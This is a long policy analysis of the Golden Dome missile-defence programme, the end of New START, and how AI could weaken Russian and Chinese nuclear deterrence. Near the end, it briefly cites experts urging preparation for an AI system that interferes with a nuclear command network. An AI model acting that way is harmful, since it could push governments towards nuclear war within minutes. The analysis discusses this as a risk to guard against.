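Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Twelve companies won awards worth $3.2 billion in April 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The Space Force will pay the money as prizes for passing four milestones. All twelve had passed the first, a set of ground tests, by August. Flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that succeeds will receive $126 million.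 In July the Pentagon ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, according to Dinner's *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (2026).

Later funding is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme has committed all its money. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through a one-off spending bill, which the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to pass. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and demanded an independent cost estimate.

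Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Guetlein says that outsiders have misunderstood his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. The largest item in the CBO's estimate is a fleet of 7,800 space-based interceptors. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* (2026) puts their purchase cost at $723 billion, so the total would fall below $500 billion without them. The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome* reports that Guetlein told Congress he would not produce the interceptors if they proved unaffordable.

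### Why most interceptors are out of reach

A satellite in low orbit passes over a launch site for only a few minutes at a time. The American Physical Society (2025) calculated how this affects a defence against North Korea, in a study that Lamb and Grego helped to lead. Its first example is the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled ICBM whose engines burn for 289 seconds. Satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to work out the missile's course. If the interceptor must strike within 285 seconds of launch, it has 220 seconds to reach the missile.

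In that time, an interceptor with a top speed of 4 km per second can reach a missile about 1,000 km away. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 million square kilometres. Interceptors in orbits tilted at 45 degrees are spread over the area between 45° north and 45° south, about 360 million square kilometres. On average, fewer than one in a hundred are within reach of the missile at any moment.

An average is not good enough, because North Korea could launch when coverage was thin. The American Physical Society estimates that guaranteeing one interceptor within reach takes about 400 in orbit. Ten missiles fired together need ten interceptors from the same patch of sky, which takes about 4,000. Roughly,

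interceptors needed ∝ missiles fired together / (interceptor speed × flight time)²

As with Sarmat, a shorter burn makes the defender's task much harder. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, which gives an interceptor only 120 seconds to reach it. The interceptor accelerates for about 40 of those seconds, so it travels only as far as it would in 100 seconds at full speed, compared with 200 against the Hwasong-15. Each interceptor can therefore reach half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the defence needs four times as many.

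| Missiles fired together | Time allowed for a decision | Interceptors for Hwasong-15 | Interceptors for Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | None | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These numbers hold only if every interceptor works, none is wasted on a decoy rocket, and the United States leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended. North Korea has no reason to space its launches more than 200 seconds apart, because that would give fresh interceptors time to move into range.

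The American Physical Society estimates that the 5,500-interceptor system would cost $100 billion to $180 billion at 2012 prices. Each extra missile in the salvo would therefore cost the defender $10 billion to $18 billion, while a new ICBM costs about $20 million. Large commercial rockets can now carry a tonne into orbit for a ninth to a sixteenth of the 2012 price, but the Pentagon has never achieved comparable savings on a whole system. Even if the total cost fell tenfold, the defender would pay 50 to 90 times as much as the attacker for each extra missile.

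### Interceptors against Hami and Sarmat

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) applies a similar model to Chinese and Russian silos. The table gives the results for interceptors that reach 4 km per second and launch 30 seconds after the missiles, with one interceptor per missile.

| Target | Missiles | Interceptors | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
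| North Korean mobile missiles with a very short burn | 4 | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| China's Hami silo field | 110 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Sarmats at Dombarovsky | 34 | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The annual cost comes from replacing satellites, which last about five years in orbits this low. The Sarmat missile looks cheap to stop only because the model counts an interception as successful up to 100 seconds after the engines burn out, by which time the missile could have released most of its warheads.

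These prices are a minimum, because Lair and colleagues deliberately assume that each interceptor costs only $1.3 million, a figure derived from a design of about 1990. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million. At that price, the fleet for Hami would cost about $900 billion, including launch.

China could also shorten its missiles' burn time. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuelled ICBM needs to be only 5% heavier to burn out in 100 seconds. They assumed a burn time of 190 seconds for the missiles at Hami. By their formula, cutting this to 100 seconds would raise the number of interceptors needed from 27,000 to about 130,000. China could also give each warhead its own small engine, so the warheads can separate as soon as the main engines stop. Russia tested such an arrangement in 2017, and some analysts suspect China's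 DF-61 uses one. An attacker could also use up interceptors with cheap unarmed rockets, or attack the satellites.

No affordable fleet could therefore stop a full Chinese launch, but a much smaller one could still worry Beijing. China's three desert silo fields all lie south of 45° north, so orbits designed to cover North Korea would cover them too. The same fleet would miss Russia's launch sites, which are further north. If missiles at Hami have a burn time similar to the Hwasong-18's, the 16,000 interceptors that could engage ten Hwasong-18s could engage only about ten of 110 missiles launched from there. But in the earlier calculation, a US attack with two warheads per silo left China with only about ten working missiles across all three fields. A defence built against North Korea might stop most of those before the interceptors in Alaska had fired. China could avoid this by launching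 all its missiles at once, on warning of an attack.

### What a limited shield could do

Golden Dome's sponsors begin their case with the growing missile threat. The Washington Times (2025) reports a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessment, released to support the programme, that missile threats to the United States will grow in "scale and sophistication" over the next decade. The Heritage Foundation calls Golden Dome the boldest missile defence effort since Reagan's. Asia Times, which is sceptical, says supporters claim the shield would limit damage, reassure allies that Washington would defend them even when its own cities were at risk, and eventually persuade rivals that attacking was pointless and negotiating was better.

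The argument for missile defence is most convincing for small attacks. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, list the cases that advocates of a limited defence cite. One missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. A coercive strike by Russia or China might use a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and a rogue Russian submarine could fire about 100 warheads. If no decoys worked and each interceptor hit half the time, the present 44 interceptors would have about an even chance of stopping all ten warheads from an accidental launch. Against 60 warheads, they would let 38 through. A larger defence could force Russia or China to choose between a massive attack and none.

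Lamb and Grego reply that even these attacks would probably include good countermeasures. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seventy years without demonstrating that it can intercept one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They do not expect the existing system, even with planned improvements, to cope reliably with more than a few simply equipped missiles for the next 15 years. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, accepts that Golden Dome might offer some protection against small states, but recommends restraint because a larger version could undermine deterrence with Russia and China.

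In their November article, Lamb and Grego argue that a missile shield can be dangerous even if it is ineffective, because rivals respond to what it might become. In their view, a programme with a vast budget and an unlimited goal will lead rivals to add warheads and new delivery systems. This is plausible, but China took about fifteen years to respond to the first interceptors, and did so only after its view of the United States had changed. A response to Golden Dome may be equally slow and depend as much on politics.

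Their other objection is that a space-based interceptor has to leave within seconds, which pushes the decision towards automation. Lair and colleagues think the CBO's fleet size implies that the interceptor would leave about 15 seconds after an enemy launch. They write that this leaves effectively no time for a decision, and that such a system might shoot down a peaceful space rocket.

### What Russia and China have said and done

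In a joint statement on strategic stability issued in Moscow on 8 May 2025, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping condemned Golden Dome as destabilising. They said the project denied the link between offensive and defensive weapons, on which arms control had rested since the ABM Treaty. They also objected to weapons in space and to the American plan to destroy missiles before launch. They were therefore objecting to the combination of defence and counterforce, not only to interceptors.

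It is harder to find anything Russia and China have done because of Golden Dome. Russia began Sarmat, Burevestnik and Poseidon long before January 2025, and China had already dug its silos and tested its orbital glider. Tests since then have continued those programmes. The DIA expects Russia's stock of manoeuvring missiles to grow from 200–300 to 1,000 within a decade, but Russia has only 12 Avangards, so most of the current stock must be shorter-range weapons.

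Lair and colleagues report that senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists have spoken of adopting the "Andropov solution", named after the Soviet leader when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviet Union planned to defeat a space-based shield with cheaper measures, such as more missiles, faster-burning engines and anti-satellite weapons, rather than build its own. These remarks express an intention, and China's existing programmes already fit it. The lack of a visible new programme is weak evidence that none will follow, because the United States has not yet flown an interceptor.

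### What New START covered

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data on where their weapons were. The treaty did not limit missile defences, warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons.

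*Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019) showed that New START covered the two new Russian weapons closest to deployment, though American critics often said the treaty ignored Russia's new weapons.

| Weapon | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Yes | It is an ICBM, and its warheads counted towards the 1,550 |
| Avangard | Yes, in practice | The treaty did not mention glide vehicles, but counted those carried on ICBMs as warheads |
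| Burevestnik and Poseidon | No | They fitted none of the treaty's categories |
| Kinzhal | No | The fighter that carries it has too short a range to count as a heavy bomber |
| Tsirkon | No | Its range is too short |

Either side could raise a "new kind" of long-range weapon in New START's joint commission, but the treaty would cover that weapon only if the other side agreed. This gap in coverage mattered little while the treaty lasted, because Russia had not visibly deployed Burevestnik or Poseidon when the treaty expired.

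### Russia's offer and the American refusal

The treaty was already weak by then. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the limits. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service cites a State Department judgement that Russia probably exceeded the warhead limit in late 2025, though not on a large scale.

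Outsiders can no longer check precisely whether Russia is within the New START limits. Kristensen and colleagues think it has stayed within them, yet they estimate that it has about 1,596 warheads on its missiles alone, above the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The excess is small enough to be an error in their count, but it could also be a real breach.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He added that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement, which tied the offer to Golden Dome. Trump let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A State Department official then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". On 11 February Russia said it would still observe the limits for as long as the United States did.

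Russia would have given up little under the offer, since it was already near the limit and has had trouble building new missiles. The offer did not include inspections, but it would have kept a limit on the warheads each side could use in a first strike, at a time when the United States was planning against two large nuclear opponents.

### How fast Russia could add warheads

Russia's missiles and bombers can carry more warheads than they do now. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by loading warheads from storage, but their current figures imply a lower maximum. They count about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 810 in storage, so loading every stored warhead would add 45%. Reaching 60% would take about 270 more, which Russia would have to build or recover from weapons awaiting dismantlement.

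Loading more warheads would take Russia hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. But bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, while the submarines would give Russia more warheads at sea, where some might survive an attack.

If, as before, a US first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's deployed warheads and 80% of the rest worked, a full upload would raise the number reaching American defences from about 144 to 208. If interceptors hit half the time, destroying the extra 64 warheads would take 128 more interceptors, nearly three times the number the United States has today.

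Uploading works much less well against space-based interceptors, because one hit during the boost phase destroys every warhead still on the missile. Russia would do better against them with more missiles, each carrying fewer warheads. It can add warheads quickly but builds missiles slowly, so it would find a working defence in space harder to counter than a larger defence in Alaska.

### Western increases

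Kristensen and colleagues link Russia's modernisation and nuclear threats to decisions by the United States, Britain and France to enlarge their arsenals. Britain acted first, raising its ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021 after earlier planning to cut to 180. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, justified the change partly by pointing to Russian missile defences, so a Western government with a small force reacted to interceptors as Lamb and Grego expect China to. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's stock of about 290 warheads and said France would stop publishing the total.

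The United States has the most room to expand its deployed arsenal. To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them once the treaty expired. The 56 extra missiles could carry up to 448 warheads, about 70% of the number needed to attack China's desert silos with two warheads per silo. China built those silos when the treaty still limited the warheads available to attack them, so reopening the tubes would give Beijing a reason to build more.

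No agreement limits this competition. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this position.

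## What AI could change

Russian and Chinese silos are already vulnerable to accurate warheads. Each country's ability to retaliate with its other forces depends mostly on the difficulty of finding missile trucks and submarines, the weakness of US missile defences, and a command system that can order a launch in time. AI could weaken all three protections, and might do so faster than Russia or China can build new missiles.

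Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They explain their reasoning at length in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They expect AI to make a disarming strike easier, but not easy enough for a leader to risk retaliation against the country's cities. Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

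### Picking out launchers on land

The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy says software could learn to recognise Chinese launchers from existing pictures, many of them taken at public parades, and then search this backlog. That would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. AI already does this kind of search well, and it would need no new satellites.

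Software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has recorded, such as one in a tunnel. Launchers are also rare, so even a small error rate produces many false targets. Suppose China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers were on the roads among 100,000 other large trucks, and the software recognised 99% of the launchers but mistook 1% of the trucks for launchers. It would flag about 131 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks. Repeated images would eliminate many of these mistakes, but a good decoy would look like a launcher every time. Without matching American AI, China could use decoys, hang nets over roads, move launchers under cloud, drive them faster or, in a war, attack the satellites.

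How good the software must be depends on what the attacker wants. Software with a 99% chance of finding each launcher has only a 27% chance of finding all 132. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.92% chance of finding each one. Limiting damage is much less demanding. On the earlier assumptions, China needs about 25 surviving launchers to get ten warheads past current US defences, so an attacker that destroyed about 82% of the launchers would bring the toll from these missiles below Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold.

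AI could therefore matter a great deal for damage limitation without making a perfect first strike possible. Winter-Levy says most academics doubt that this would change much, while in US policy the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty matters.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". If both sides have similar software, the hider can test its decoys against programs like the attacker's. But the hider cannot be sure which sensors the attacker has, and may find out too late that a decoy has failed.

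### Following submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines, but background noise drowns out the quiet ones. AI could combine faint signs that mean little separately, such as a weak sound, a small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and a wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which he says can detect submarines down to 200 m, and underwater drones that follow submarines after they are detected.

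Physics limits these methods. If clear ocean water removes 3% of the laser light per metre, only about five parts in a million remain after travelling down to 200 m and back. Murky coastal water removes far more, and cloud blocks the beam entirely. Drones have to be close to a submarine to detect its sound. If each could detect a quiet submarine 5 km away, watching the whole South China Sea would take about 45,000 drones. China could sabotage drones near its coast, or fool them by playing recorded submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

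An attacker would need far fewer drones if it could follow each submarine from port. A few dozen drones outside the main Chinese base at Longpo might be more useful than thousands in the open sea. But Chinese forces would be hunting for them there, and a drone that can keep up with a submarine for weeks is much harder to build than one that waits and listens.

Winter-Levy says a single submarine that escaped could ruin a first strike, because it might carry as many as 200 warheads. The largest submarines can carry that many, but a Chinese submarine carries only 12 missiles, and on the earlier assumptions, present US defences would stop nearly all of them. Better tracking would therefore threaten China's submarines most, but they currently add little to its ability to retaliate.

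### More hits from the same interceptors

AI could also improve the interceptors the United States already has. It might predict a warhead's path sooner, combine data from several sensors and distinguish warheads from decoys more reliably. China could then need a much larger arsenal. In the earlier table, a Chinese planner who expects 5% of his warheads to survive a first strike needs 700 to get ten past the 44 interceptors. That assumes each interceptor hits half the time, and that the 28 warheads reaching the defences face one or two interceptors each. If better software raised the hit rate to 90%, about 50 warheads would have to reach the defences, and he would need about 1,240 before the strike.

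The change would affect Russia much less. After losing 90% of its deployed warheads, it could still expect about 144 to reach the US defences. At a 90% hit rate, the interceptors would stop about 40 of them instead of 22.

There is no evidence that AI can achieve a 90% hit rate against a capable opponent. If a warhead inside a balloon and an empty balloon look the same to every sensor, software cannot tell them apart. The software also needs examples to learn from, and rivals have good reason to hide their real decoys. Winter-Levy suggests they could stage misleading missile tests to teach American software the wrong signs. A rival can also avoid interceptors by using a weapon like Poseidon or smuggling a bomb into the country.

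### Delaying an order

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could try to disable warning systems or block launch orders. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over such a network outright. But he thinks AI such as Anthropic's Mythos, which has proved good at finding software flaws, could help an attacker confuse or delay a warning.

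Delaying an alert might be enough to prevent a launch on warning. In the earlier example of a submarine missile fired at the Yulin silos, China's leaders have four minutes between the first alert and the last moment to order a launch. Malware that held up the alert for five minutes would make it arrive too late, without destroying anything.

The attacker cannot rehearse an attack on China's real command network, because if China discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. The attacker has to practise on a copy, which is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Command networks also contain many separate parts, and the American one has more than 150 systems. Some countries have bunkers about 700 m underground, which AI can find but which are too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy.

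States can add backup networks, use older equipment that does not connect to computers, and use their own AI to look for flaws. They can also arrange for their forces to retaliate without contact with the leadership. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions, and Russia has a system called Perimeter.

Other precautions are more dangerous. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of the Foreign Affairs article, says that states worried about their command systems may require fewer steps to launch a counterattack. This would give an attacker fewer steps to disrupt, but it would also leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

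### How much cheaper weapons could get

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make a country's weapons much cheaper than its rival's. A defender that spends $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the competition, but it wins if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit all at once.

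Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller cost reduction than the tenfold one he suggests. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research takes 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and production and operations 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require production and operations to become between two-thirds and four-fifths cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too, and larger ones in the defence industry, which spends heavily on paperwork and security clearances, but materials, factories and launches would still cost money.

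His example also starts from a favourable cost ratio. By the American Physical Society's figures, a space-based defence would cost 50 to 90 times as much as each extra North Korean missile it had to counter, even after a tenfold saving. If cheaper rockets cut the cost by another factor of ten, the defender would still pay five to nine times as much as the attacker.

AI might instead invent a weapon whose cost nobody has estimated. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this is possible, and this possibility is the hardest part of the case to test. The designers would still have to build the weapon in quantity and show that it works, which usually takes years and is hard to hide.

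### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

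The figure refers to how quickly Washington could decide. A faster American decision does not shorten a missile's flight, so China would still have about half an hour after the launch of a US land-based missile, or perhaps 15 minutes after a launch from a submarine. Some coverage, including in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, instead presents the figure as the time any government, including Beijing, would have to decide in a nuclear crisis.

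A 90-second decision could still be dangerous for mobile launchers. Suppose a satellite detects a truck leaving its tunnel and then loses it, and a missile from a nearby submarine needs ten minutes to arrive. If Washington takes 30 minutes to decide, a truck travelling at 40 km per hour could be anywhere within 27 km of where it was last detected, and covering that area would take at least 29 large warheads. If Washington decides in 90 seconds, the truck is within 8 km, and five warheads are enough. This would explain why Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, warns that the United States might be able to strike as soon as it detects any missile movement.

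The studies are evidence of Chinese researchers' fears but don't establish what AI can do. Researchers who want money for better sensors or faster command systems have a reason to describe American technology as formidable. Chinese researchers also don't reliably know how American leaders would use AI in a nuclear crisis. A president could refuse to decide in 90 seconds even if the software made that possible.

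But the fears can affect policy even if they are exaggerated. According to Al Bayan, researchers at the academy think faster American data processing could force China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal. A study this year from two Chinese military institutes warned that AI in China's own command system could amplify false data in a crisis.

China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. Al Bayan describes work on algorithms that would let ballistic and hypersonic missiles manoeuvre around US interceptors. If the algorithms work, they would offset some of the benefit the United States gets from better software, but they would not help a missile destroyed before launch. Nothing published shows that a deployed Chinese missile uses them.

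### Sabotage before a rival pulls ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it could undermine their deterrents. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a state that alone controlled it might quickly develop "superweapons", including much better missile defences and cyberweapons. Other states would start with covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

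Critics question whether such threats would work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to several of them, quotes an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They argue that the threat gives a country little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project down, because the country would have to spend heavily on protecting it. They would reserve the strongest threats for a project in which AI conducts AI research without people.

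Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than they expected. Officials would not have detected the model by counting chips and data centres. A government might therefore overlook a breakthrough, or attack a data centre running ordinary consumer services.

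*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But leaving a company's systems easy to sabotage would also make them easy to steal.

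Sabotage also depends on nuclear deterrence. China could bomb an American data centre only if it believed that its nuclear weapons would limit the American response. If it waited until AI had made those weapons vulnerable, it would lose that protection, so it would have to act while the danger was still uncertain. Pimpale likewise thinks sabotage would work only if it came early.

Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that leads to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as Cold War governments did with their nuclear forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both proposals make most sense if a lead in AI is temporary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney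 doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja, who also quote them, reply that AI which improves itself could turn a few months into a much larger gap.

### Slow construction and quick alerts

Winter-Levy's test compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state can adapt. Russian and Chinese responses since 2002 give some idea of how fast such a state can adapt.

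| Response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Avangard, from the end of the ABM Treaty to the first missiles on duty | 17 years |
| China's desert silos, from the start of construction to the first loaded missiles | About 5 years |
| Adding stored warheads to Russian ICBMs | Several years |
| Adding stored warheads to Russian submarines | Months |
| Adding stored warheads to Russian bombers | Hours or days |
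| Raising alert levels and dispersing mobile launchers | Days or less |

If AI gave the United States a serious advantage within two years, a rival would not have time to respond by building new silos or a new kind of missile. It would have to change how it used the weapons it already had. Within a few days, China could fit warheads to its missiles, send its launchers into the field and authorise launch on warning. In the earlier example of 100 armed silo missiles, launching on warning raised the number of warheads that got through from probably none to about 58.

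The quickest responses also carry the highest risk of accidental war. China's leaders might hand warheads to officers they do not trust, and a false alarm in peacetime would become far more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that any state in this position will take high-risk steps to preserve deterrence if AI threatens to overcome it.

The attacker would also be slow, because it would have to test its systems, change its war plans and rehearse a strike with thousands of steps, none of which it could try out on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. If China noticed the danger, it could raise its alert level well before the United States was ready to attack.

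China might not notice, however, because better software for studying existing images is harder to see than a field of interceptors or a new constellation of radar satellites. Winter-Levy thinks this kind of progress could create a larger window of vulnerability, because other states might not know about it. They might also suspect a breakthrough that had not happened, and put their forces on high alert for years.

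### Where the missile defence analogy fails

The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, then took years to build its interceptors at sites that satellites could photograph. China could leave its nuclear force small for about 15 years because it could watch the American programme grow. A government that cannot see a rival's software improve has less reason to wait before expanding its own force.

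An American advantage that came from AI would also be easier to attack at its source. Advanced AI depends on large data centres and a fragile chip supply chain, so Russia and China could try sabotage instead of building more missiles. Sabotage would be risky, but neither country had a comparable option in 2002, because bombing a few buildings could not have stopped American warheads from becoming more accurate.

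AI also spreads more easily than missile technology. Russia spent decades making a glide vehicle work, but a country that is months behind in AI may soon have software similar to its rival's. The leader might then lose its advantage before using it to produce any weapons, unless AI research accelerated sharply.

The analogy still holds for anything that depends on hardware. Thousands of satellites or underwater drones need factories, launches and tests, however quickly AI designs them, so a rival would have advance warning. The analogy is weakest for cyberattacks and image analysis, where the United States could gain an advantage by installing new software on machines it already has.

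### Promises of human control

Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions one of the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

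The understanding does not clearly add anything on nuclear weapons. Al Bayan reports that a joint statement from the summit, which Putin also attended, called for more dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not cover AI in nuclear forces. Biden and Xi had already affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024, and Al Bayan says the United States and China have held no formal talks on rules or verification since then.

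A promise of human control rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which no government is known to want, but it still allows software to find launchers, judge whether a warning is real or recommend a strike. A president who approved a strike within 90 seconds because a computer recommended it would still be keeping the promise. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, says that no state has handed the launch decision to AI, but that AI now shapes the information leaders would use to make it.

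The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other accountable. Verification would be difficult even if they agreed on a definition, since an inspector could confirm that someone had to press a button but not that they had time to disagree.

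Governments may still find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on the forces themselves. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests this and announces a project to look for measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Such an incident could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Lalwani also recommends that states check their own nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit, which they can do without an agreement.
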